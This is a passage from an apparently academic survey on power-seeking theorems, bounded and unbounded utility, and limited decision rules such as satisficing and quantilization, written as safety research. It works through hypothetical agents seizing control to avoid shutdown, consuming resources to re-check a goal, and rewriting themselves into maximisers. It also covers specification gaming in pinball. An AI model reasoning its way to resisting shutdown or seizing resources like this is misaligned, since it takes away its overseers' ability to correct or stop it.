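All three routes depend on the premise that taking more resources has no drawbacks for the agent, or at least that the drawbacks are smaller than the gains. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers the suggestion that the drawbacks will be small for a superintelligence because it will be so capable. He objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. People who accept the orthogonality thesis shouldn't do that without evidence. For example, a very capable agent might dislike spending time away from its calculations.

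This is a good objection to general claims about superintelligent agents, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's example. Bostrom specifies that the agent wants a million paperclips and nothing else, so it doesn't mind the work or what happens to the rest of the world. It has a reason not to acquire extra resources only if doing so would put the paperclips at risk.

Early theorems by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the role of indifference more precise. As Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, their model divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. A "cheap lunch" is a way of using a region that returns at least the resources the agent put in. An agent that is indifferent to a region will take a cheap lunch there if the proceeds let it achieve more elsewhere. An agent that cares about the region will take one if the gain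 elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region.

Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He adds that designers would naturally give a high weight to the region where people live. Whether they could do so reliably is a separate question.

The theorems are more encouraging for a finite goal, because a little concern for people could outweigh all the remaining benefits of checking. The agent that is 99.9% sure of its million paperclips can gain at most 0.001 by checking further. If it also valued leaving people's resources alone at 0.002, it would never take them to keep checking. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors, partly because a state may care somewhat about the welfare of people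 elsewhere.

Thorstad suggests bounded utilities as one way to make harmful trade-offs less attractive. Bostrom's example shows why a bound isn't enough on its own. An agent whose only goal is to make exactly a million paperclips can get a utility of at most 1, but because it cares about nothing else, it has no reason to give up even the last fraction of that utility.

### Deadlines and yearly targets

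Gallow gives an example of an agent with good reason not to gather resources. Its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It doesn't need to enhance its own cognition or develop new technology, and doing so would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

One critic replied that the agent would fetch the milk first and might then take over the planet to confirm that it had done so. This argument holds if late milk is still worth something. Suppose a delivery loses half its value with every hour of delay, and the agent is 99.9% sure that the milk arrived. If it finds a mistake after ten hours, it can still bring another quart, worth about a thousandth of a prompt delivery. Checking for that long therefore has an expected value of at most about a millionth of a prompt delivery. This is tiny but above zero, and the goal has no deadline after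 which late milk becomes worthless.

The critic proposes limiting the goal in both scale and time, for example to a quart of milk within the next ten minutes, or a million paperclips today. When the time is up, the agent has either succeeded or failed, and more checking can't change the result. A goal limited only in scale still allows over-verification, while one limited only in time, such as "as many paperclips as possible today", would give the agent a reason to use everything it could reach before midnight.

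This seems broadly right, with two qualifications. An agent that can doubt its memory can also doubt its clock, and if acting has no downside, even a very small chance that the ten minutes aren't over gives it a reason to act. A deadline therefore makes the remaining gain shrink very quickly, but the agent will stop only if acting has some small downside. A deadline also doesn't restrict what the agent does beforehand, which matters a great deal if the deadline is fifty years away.

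The critic argues that a yearly target, such as exactly ten million paperclips every year, should be safe too. Converting the Earth into recounting equipment might make this year's success very slightly more likely. But it could also set off a geological disaster, anger an omnipotent Creator, if one exists, or provoke human resistance, and any of these could stop production next year. Each seems more likely than a miscount that thousands of recounts missed.

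In an invented example, each successful year is worth 1 and the agent expects to operate for a hundred years. Another thousand recounts would add one in a million to this year's chance of success. If taking the Earth's resources to do them carried a one in ten thousand chance of ending production for the other 99 years, the expected loss would be 0.0099, nearly ten thousand times the expected gain, so the agent would do better not to take them.

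However, the same interest in future years gives the agent a reason to defend itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people shut it down for good. It can expect only about 63 successful years out of a hundred. If it could seize control with an 80% chance of securing all hundred years and a 20% chance of losing everything, it would expect 80 successful years, so it would try. The critic's argument removes the worry about endless checking but not the one about endless defence. If the goal has no last year, its total value may also have no upper limit, even though each year's target is finite.

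A goal that started afresh every January would avoid this problem, but only if the agent pursuing one year's goal didn't care whether it achieved the next. This would really be a series of separate goals, each with a deadline.

### What the results on power-seeking establish

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that certain things would help most agents and that many agents are likely to pursue them. Critics accept the first claim more readily than the second. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would probably help him achieve his ends, but that he isn't likely to try to become one because the money isn't worth the effort to him.

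In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes a much stronger claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". On this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some instrumental values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. To show that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it at any length, he notes that money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to establish the stronger claim, and that the leading arguments don't.

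In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the idea that getting resources "promotes" a goal. If this means making the goal more likely to be achieved, we have to ask "more likely than what?" Sharadin thinks the best answer is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. If people would fight back, taking over a power station might promote the goal of having exactly a million paperclips compared with doing nothing, but might not compared with quietly recounting the paperclips. He concludes that the existing accounts of promotion don't support Bostrom's argument.

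Sharadin also thinks that any such reasons to acquire extreme amounts of resources would probably be very weak. This is true of the agent with a million paperclips, whose reason to continue is worth at most 0.001. But the weakness of that reason matters only if the agent also has some reason not to continue, and the cost argument depends on the same condition.

Other results concern agents whose goals we know nothing about. Gallow imagines that a superintelligent agent's desires are picked at random, so that it is no more likely to want one possible future than any other. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires, and that allow more choices later. For example, suppose a different prize is available on each of ten days and the agent can take only one. There is a one in ten chance that the first prize is its favourite, so it will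 usually wait. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the general idea that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. A bias towards having more choices can even lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose the safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette brings the same choice again. The agent may well play roulette, because more of its possible plans begin that way.

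These results have little bearing on a finite goal that someone has deliberately chosen. In Gallow's model, how much the agent likes one possible future is independent of how much it likes another. But an agent that wants exactly a million paperclips likes every future with a million paperclips equally, whether or not there are any people in it. Random selection would almost never produce such a goal. Gallow's results therefore neither show that the agent is dangerous nor refute Bostrom's argument about it.

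A well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues relies on a different kind of counting. In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several states it can move between, or a shutdown state it can never leave. They swap the rewards among the states and find that at least as many of the resulting arrangements favour entering a room as favour shutting down. They suggest that agents will therefore tend to resist shutdown.

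Thorstad replies that we could replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent could move between but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would then go to Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to fix. If we think a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, then counting states isn't a good way to predict what it will do. He also argues that we can't infer much about an agent's character from how many bad options it has. For example, adding blackmail and murder to the ways he could harm an old lady doesn't make him less likely to help her across the street.

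In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. He proves that an expected utility maximiser with randomly chosen goals is practically certain to prefer a new position that widens this range in every direction, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Extra money or energy might widen the range in this way if it helped with any goal.

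Every goal in Tarsney's model has bounded value, with utilities between 0 and 1, so putting a ceiling on value doesn't remove the reason to want power. But an agent that could already guarantee its best outcome would have nothing to gain from more power, and Tarsney's condition could never hold for it. The theorem can still apply if, as Bostrom claims, the agent is never quite certain that it has achieved its goal.

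Tarsney also shows that such an agent would accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome in order to gain power. How much risk it would accept depends on how close it already is to success. If it is 99.9% sure of its million paperclips and more power would make it 99.95% sure, it will accept at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing them in the attempt. If it is only 60% sure and more power would make it 90% sure, it will accept a risk of up to one in three. An agent with an easy finite goal may therefore be very cautious, while one with a difficult finite goal could be quite reckless.

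Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to get others, so Tarsney's condition will rarely hold exactly. He argues that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants, which makes instrumental convergence less useful for prediction. He expects it to be more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. For an agent with a finite goal, such power could also remove the risk of human resistance, which was one of its few reasons to stop.

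## What goes wrong when value has no upper limit

An agent that wants a million paperclips has almost nothing left to gain once it is 99.9% sure of reaching that goal. If a goal has no upper limit, there is always more to gain, so maximizing expected utility can require giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of something better. In some cases, expected utility theory gives no guidance at all. Putting an upper limit on value removes these problems but has other strange consequences.

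### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the basic problem in a letter of 1713. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars, where *n* is the number of flips. Heads on the first flip pays 2 dollars, on the second 4 and on the third 8. The expected prize is

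$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n}\cdot 2^n = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty$$

Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price for a single game, although every prize is finite and there is a 75% chance of winning 4 dollars or less. A player who paid 1,000 dollars would profit only if the first nine flips were all tails, which has a chance of 1 in 512.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this game is lying, because no bank has unlimited money. If the bank ends the game after 30 flips, the largest prize is about a billion dollars and the expected prize is only $30. But if the player thinks there is any chance the offer is genuine, the expected prize is still infinite, because multiplying an infinite value by even a tiny probability leaves it infinite.

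Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, so that twenty million coins are worth no more than ten million. He also considered valuing money at its square root, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in 1738. A player who has no other money and values it at its logarithm would rate the game the same as 4 dollars for certain. But square roots and logarithms grow without limit, so larger prizes bring the paradox back, as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. Prizes of 10<sup>2</sup>, 10<sup>4</sup>, 10<sup>8</sup> dollars and so on have base-ten logarithms of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes the expected utility infinite again.

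A ceiling on utility holds up better. Suppose an agent's utility for *w* dollars is 1 − 1/*w*, where *w* is at least 1. The original game is then worth

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n}\left(1-\frac{1}{2^n}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A sure prize of 3 dollars also has a utility of 2/3, so the agent values the game at 3 dollars. Menger's larger prizes raise this to about 199 dollars, but no list of prizes can bring the expected utility above 1.

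### Which axioms leave room for unbounded utility

Decision theorists usually defend expected utility by deriving it from axioms about preferences. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. If every gamble has finitely many outcomes, these axioms allow utility to be unbounded, because a sum of finitely many finite numbers is always finite. For example, an agent that values every dollar equally satisfies all the axioms.

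This changes if the gambles include the St Petersburg game. One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as B. Let A be the game, B a sure 4 dollars and C a sure 2 dollars. For the agent that values every dollar equally, any chance of playing the game, however small, is better than 4 dollars, while a zero chance leaves only 2 dollars. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as 4 dollars, so continuity fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these axioms among those that imply bounded utility, which is right only if gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.

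L. J. Savage's 1954 axioms do imply that utility is bounded. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each of infinitely many states of the world, so the St Petersburg game counts as an act. Savage also assumed, roughly, that if act A is at least as good as every outcome act B could have, then A is at least as good as B. Suppose utility were unbounded, and compare the game with a sweetened version that pays 3 dollars instead of 2 for heads on the first flip. The sweetened version is better, since it pays more in that case and the same in all the others. But the original game is worth more than any finite prize, and the sweetened version pays only finite prizes, so by Savage's assumption the original is at least as good, which is a contradiction.

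*Utility need not be bounded* accepts that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility, but treats this as a flaw in the axioms. It proposes replacements that construct probability and utility in the same way but allow utility to be unbounded.

### Fanaticism and the devil's tickets

If utility has no upper limit, an expected utility maximiser will be a fanatic. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines fanaticism as the view that any good outcome is worse than a tiny chance of some far greater good, and any bad outcome is better than a tiny chance of some far greater disaster. For example, if every year of happy life counts the same, a one-in-a-trillion chance of more than 100 trillion years is better than 100 years for certain. Making each further year count for less doesn't prevent this unless the total value has a ceiling. If a life is worth the base-ten logarithm of its length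 in years and the loser of the gamble gets one year, a long enough life for the winner still makes the gamble better, though the number of years would need over two trillion digits.

Most people would refuse gambles like these, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is surprisingly hard to refuse them consistently. In its example, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

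| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who makes all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

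A theory of value has three ways to deal with this. A *reckless* theory, which is close to what Russell calls fanatical, recommends giving up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A *timid* theory stops the trading at some payoff, where no increase, however large, makes up for a slight fall in probability. A *non-transitive* theory can rank every ticket above the one before it without ranking the last above the first. These are the only options, because if a larger payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability, a finite number of such falls leads from certainty to any chance above zero.

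An expected utility maximiser is timid if its utility is bounded and reckless if its utility is unbounded. Consider the agent with utility 1 − 1/*w*, where *w* is one plus the number of years it gains. It accepts the first three trades, which raise its possible gain to 1,000 years and its expected utility to about 0.9960. It refuses the fourth, which would raise the possible gain to 10,000 years but lower its expected utility to 0.9959.

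### Gambles that are better than themselves

Several results suggest that unbounded preferences are incoherent, at least if they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. That would be a more serious problem than a willingness to take long shots, which might just be an unusual taste.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes Lin, who values every dollar equally and has a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game and to add 100 dollars. The swap seems well worth the 50 dollars she has to spend on travel. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's game has already finished and paid 16 dollars. Her own ticket is still worth more than any finite sum to her, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever finite amount the other ticket had paid, so she could have foreseen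 that staying at home was certain to turn out better.

Lin violates a principle that most decision theorists accept when a question has finitely many answers. If you would prefer one option to another whatever the answer turned out to be, you should prefer it before you know the answer. People who violate this principle can end up choosing a plan that is certain to do worse than another available plan, or paying to avoid learning something. Russell and Isaacs argue that these are equally good reasons to accept the principle for questions with infinitely many answers, and that doing so means rejecting unbounded utility.

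The condition they arrive at is slightly weaker than a bound. It rules out an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last. It still allows one good to be infinitely better than another, as Aquinas thought God was compared with created goods, provided there isn't an endless series of ever higher goods.

Paul Christiano found a contradiction without assuming that the agent has a utility function at all. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility Results for Unbounded Utilities*, needs only an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. Suppose a lottery pays nothing with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. Now improve every outcome:

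- Replace nothing with an even chance of 1 or nothing.
- Replace 1 with an even chance of 3 or nothing.
- Replace 3 with an even chance of 9 or nothing, and continue in the same way.

Each replacement is better than what it replaces. But the new lottery pays nothing with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. It pays 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, so it is the same lottery we started with. If improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, this lottery is better than itself.

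The problem gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery has outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we group the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every group is bad on balance. If we leave the first outcome by itself and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every group is good. So the lottery seems both worse and better than getting nothing.

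These arguments all combine infinitely many comparisons, and a defender of unbounded utility can reject that step. Several readers of Christiano's post suggested requiring only that agents can combine finitely many gambles. Unbounded utility would then be harmless as long as extreme outcomes were improbable enough to keep every expectation finite. Christiano replied that his actual uncertainty about the world already seems to be like a St Petersburg game, at least for the expected number of happy people.

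A mathematical result gives a reason to take this reply seriously. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express, as the ideal agent AIXI does. He assumes that these probabilities don't shrink faster than some computable function, and proves that a computable utility function has finite expectations only if it is bounded. This is because short programs can produce enormous numbers. A few more symbols can turn a program that outputs 10<sup>10</sup> into one that outputs 10 to the power 10<sup>10</sup>. Even if the extra symbols make a hypothesis a thousand times less probable, its contribution to expected utility grows hugely. De Blanc constructs a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities outgrow every computable function, so infinitely many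 of them each contribute at least 1 in absolute value, and the sum can't converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts repeatedly with its environment and judges outcomes by what it perceives. If there is no limit to how good its perceptions can be, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined, and if there is also no limit to how bad they can be, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The agent then can't use expected utility to choose between policies, even if nobody has offered it a bet. It could avoid this by ruling out some computable environments or by having a utility function that no program can compute. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about something other than its own perceptions, though that agent's expected utilities might still diverge. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility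 function may be the simplest solution.

### The price of a bound

Suppose the agent with utility 1 − 1/*w* has 1,000 dollars, which gives it a utility of 0.999. Someone offers it a gamble with a 99.8% chance of a gain, however large, and a 0.2% chance of falling to 1 dollar. No gain can raise its utility to 1, so the gamble's expected utility is below 0.998 and the agent refuses. If it had 400 dollars, it would accept as long as winning left it with more than about 2,000. Any utility function with an upper limit leads to refusals like this at some level of wealth, including the exponential utility that some researchers propose for AI systems.

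A natural response is to let utility approach its ceiling more slowly, which puts off the problem. With utility *w*/(*w* + 10<sup>12</sup>), for example, 200 dollars are worth almost exactly twice as much as 100. But an agent with this utility function would give up a sure 100 dollars for a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion. Its expected utilities are always finite, so it avoids the contradictions, but it still accepts some bets that it will almost certainly lose. Ruling those out requires utility to level off earlier, which makes the extreme caution start earlier too.

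Beckstead and Thomas describe a way of reaching a reckless conclusion without trading away anything certain. The example starts with a plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. The second plan seems much better, because if it saves anyone, it almost certainly saves ten times as many people, and at worst it saves one fewer. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller, so after 1,000 changes in all, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> people and otherwise saves no one. A timid theory may have to deny that this is better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000.

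They also argue that if the value of the world has a ceiling, how much good we can do depends on things we can't affect. If enough wonderful lives had already existed in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value. This is hard to believe, though it is a stronger objection to a ceiling on the value of the whole world than to a ceiling on what one person wants for herself.

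Bounded value can even lead an agent to prefer a benefit that is unlikely to materialise. In another of their cases, the people of a utopia have good records of a happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. They can choose a benefit for everyone now that comes only if the records are true, or a benefit for a few people that comes only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing, so the second option may be better. The agent that keeps recounting its paperclips reasons similarly, because it can add value only in the unlikely case that it has miscounted.

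### Who accepts which consequence

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a rational agent's utility should be bounded because this avoids the St Petersburg paradox. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports a similar argument by Robert Aumann: without a bound, a gamble with an arbitrarily small chance of some prize would be better than a long and happy life. Russell and Isaacs don't trust such intuitions about huge numbers, citing an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. Christiano calls giving up unbounded utility by far the easiest way out of the contradictions, but he doubts that people can decide not to have unbounded preferences. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams as the classic defender of a limit on the value of additional years of life, though they doubt he was right.

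Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton avoid recklessness by ignoring very small probabilities, an idea that goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli. But whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is too large to ignore, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold.

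Alan Hájek and Harris Nover accept that the St Petersburg game is worth any finite price, because a game that stops after *n* flips is worth *n* and the full game is better than every such game. Others reject a bound because of what it implies about ordinary prudence. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines Vann McGee's proof that unbounded utility exposes an agent to sure losses, but McGee himself found a bound unreasonable. He argued that, with a bound, we should give up a thousand years of perfect happiness for a Snickers bar today if the happiness started far enough in the future. Russell and Isaacs, who argue against unbounded utility, agree that this preference seems weird and admit that they don't know what to think.

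Larry Temkin has examined at length the option of giving up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to take it, but they think their paradox is a fair reason to become more confident in it. They don't settle on any of the three options.

Much of McGee's objection is about what is good, whereas the contradictions are about how to choose. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an agent's utility can be bounded even if value is not. Someone could believe that every extra life saved is worth as much as the one before, but be so averse to risk that her utility levels off. She would avoid the contradictions without claiming that the billionth life matters less than the first, but she would still refuse some very good gambles.

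Merely doubting that utility should be bounded may make her reckless, though. Suppose she thinks a bounded theory is probably right but gives a 1% chance to an unbounded one, and she handles this uncertainty by adding the two theories' utilities with a positive weight on each. The sum is unbounded, however small the weight on the unbounded theory. To stay timid, she would have to be certain that the unbounded theory is false or handle her moral uncertainty differently, for instance by following only the theory she finds most probable.

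## Decision rules that stop short of the maximum

A ceiling on value changes what an agent wants, but researchers have also proposed changing how it chooses. The agent could then want as many paperclips as possible and still pass over the plan that would produce the most. The oldest such rule is satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best one.

### Two reasons to settle for less

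Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't work out which option is best. One of his examples was selling a house. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, so he sets a price he would be happy with and takes the first offer that reaches it. If no offer comes close, he lowers the price.

With enough information, he could calculate the best price to hold out for. Suppose he gets one offer a week, anywhere between 200,000 and 300,000 dollars with equal probability, and each week of waiting costs him 1,000. He should then accept any offer above about 286,000, because the expected gain from waiting another week would be less than 1,000. But a real seller doesn't know the range of offers. Satisficing saves him from having to decide how much time to spend finding out, how much time to spend on that decision,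 and so on.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote defended the stronger claim that a rational person may turn down something she knows to be better. For example, someone who has had a good lunch might skip an afternoon snack because she is fine as she is, even though she would enjoy it and it would do her no harm. Slote thought this was not irrational. Philip Pettit replied that being good enough is a reason to choose an option, but not a reason to choose it over a better one. Pettit accepted satisficing as a strategy for someone who can't easily compare all the options, which is closer to what Simon had in mind.

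Learning more affects the two kinds of satisficer differently. If a reliable friend told the seller that a much better offer would arrive tomorrow, he would wait. The woman who skips the snack already knows what she is giving up, so being told about it would not change her choice. An artificial agent that satisfices only because searching takes a lot of computation will therefore act more and more like a maximiser as computation becomes more plentiful. To limit a very capable agent, designers would need something more like Slote's kind of satisficing. Pettit's objection then becomes a practical problem, because an agent with no reason to prefer the lesser option may also have no reason to remain the kind of agent that chooses it.

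### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, the agent is content when it is 90% sure it has made ten. It does not need to make more or keep counting, so it seems to avoid over-verification.

However, a satisficer can reach the level by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so replacing the satisficer with a maximiser normally can't lower the expected number of paperclips. It could if others punish the agent for being a maximiser. If making paperclips requires a complicated plan and rewriting its own program is easy, the agent may rewrite itself and leave the planning to its successor.

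A reader, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, which she can refuse to get 10 instead. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and so have an expected total of 9, which meets the target, so Sally rewrites herself as one. Another reader pointed out that she could instead commit to the best overall strategy before the toss, but it is not much more reassuring if she acts like a maximiser without rewriting herself.

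Others objected that a satisficer whose expected utility is already high enough has no reason to change. Armstrong agreed that the agent might stay as it is, but becoming a maximiser would also satisfy it. His argument is therefore strongest as the claim that a satisficer has no reason not to become a maximiser. Whether it does depends on how it breaks ties, which the satisficing rule doesn't specify.

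Armstrong's argument depends on what is capped. His agent caps the *expected* number of paperclips, so it would accept a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, which is 10 paperclips in expectation. An agent that caps the value of the paperclips themselves at 9 would refuse this gamble and make nine paperclips. It would also be wary of handing over to an agent that wanted as many as possible, because that agent would take the gamble. In Sally's game, the agent with capped value would value 9 and 10 equally and have no motive to rewrite itself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. He was right, and it would go back to counting its paperclips obsessively.

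### Harmful plans that are good enough

Even a satisficer that never rewrote itself could do a lot of damage. Suppose it needs 32 paperclips and will accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Ordering a box from a shop passes this test, but so does taking over a steelworks. The rule doesn't favor the shop or make the agent consider it first.

Choosing at random among the acceptable plans doesn't necessarily keep an agent from picking a harmful one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are harmful, and all 10 meet the threshold because they are forceful, while only 99 of the 990 harmless plans do. The agent then chooses among 109 plans and picks a harmful one about 9% of the time, although only 1% of the original plans are harmful. A higher threshold could make this worse by excluding more of the harmless plans.

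Designers could add a second threshold for harm, but they would then have to specify what counts as harmful. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that an agent with enough separate requirements would find it hard to meet them all with a plan that neglected everything else people care about. This is plausible when the requirements cover much of what matters, but the agent could still sacrifice anything they leave out.

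### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that relies on a source of actions people already trust, rather than on a list of harms. One such source is the actions a human might take in the same situation, each with its usual probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, describes the resulting agent, a quantilizer, as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximiser. A quantilizer works in three steps.

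1. Take the trusted distribution *D*, which gives each action *a* a probability *D*(*a*).
2. Rank the actions by how well they score on the objective.
3. Keep the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability, and choose one of them at random, in proportion to *D*.

The third step discards a fraction 1 − *q* of the probability and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1. An action that survives becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before. (If the cut-off falls in the middle of an action's probability, that action gets a little less.) So if *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*,

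$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that an action does, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds for every non-negative harm function *h*, so nobody has to know which actions are harmful.

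For example, suppose the trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans that score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. The top-scoring plan is catastrophic, and the objective doesn't reflect this.

| Rule | Chance of the catastrophic plan | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | 1 in 1,000 | 500.5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 950.5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 995.5 |
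| Maximiser | Certain | 1,000 |

The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gets about 95% of the maximiser's score with a hundredth of its risk. A smaller *q* adds little to the score here and makes a catastrophe much more likely.

This is a favourable example, because many ordinary plans score nearly as well as the best one. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a certain disease, an agent would need *q* to be around a billionth to have a good chance of finding it, and the bound would then allow a billion times the usual harm. A quantilizer is therefore much more useful for tasks that people sometimes do well than for tasks they almost never manage.

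Quantilizing also partly addresses Armstrong's point that becoming a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice. MIRI notes that becoming a maximiser isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the trusted distribution rarely includes building a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely build one, even if doing so would score extremely well.

### What the bound requires

The condition that harm is never negative is easy to overlook. Suppose that half of the trusted actions do 1,000 units of harm that the objective doesn't measure, and the other half do 1,000 units of unmeasured good. The average harm across the trusted distribution is then zero. But if the harmful actions score higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 always does 1,000 units of harm, which is more than any multiple of that average.

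Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee holds. Quantilization gives the best guaranteed performance if there is a limit to how much good the objective leaves out. If there is only a limit to how much harm it leaves out, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or plain maximisation. If there is neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

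Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulated games, training them on between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts. In each game, maximising the proxy led to bad results. In video pinball, for instance, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers and leaving it to bounce. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in controlling a hopping robot, with *q* at 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, so whether it applied doesn't seem to explain the results very well. One reason may be that the agents had to learn the trusted distribution from a limited number of examples.

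A language model is a natural candidate for the trusted distribution because it already gives a probability to each answer a person might write. An approximate quantilizer could draw 1,000 answers from the model, score them, and pick one of the best 100 at random. A simpler method is to draw ten answers and keep the best. Either method makes any particular answer at most ten times as likely as it would be in a single draw from the model. For the simpler method, this is because each of the ten draws has only the usual chance of producing that answer. But neither method makes the model trustworthy. If one in ten of its answers is harmful, the bound allows every chosen answer to be harmful.

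Other ways of staying close to a trusted distribution have no such bound. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* treats the quantilizer as one extreme of a family of rules that reward a high score but penalise departures from the trusted distribution. Another rule in the family multiplies each action's trusted probability by an exponential function of its score. If the catastrophic plan scored far above the other 999, this rule could choose it almost every time. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so it would still choose the plan 1 time in 100.

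### Many choices in a row

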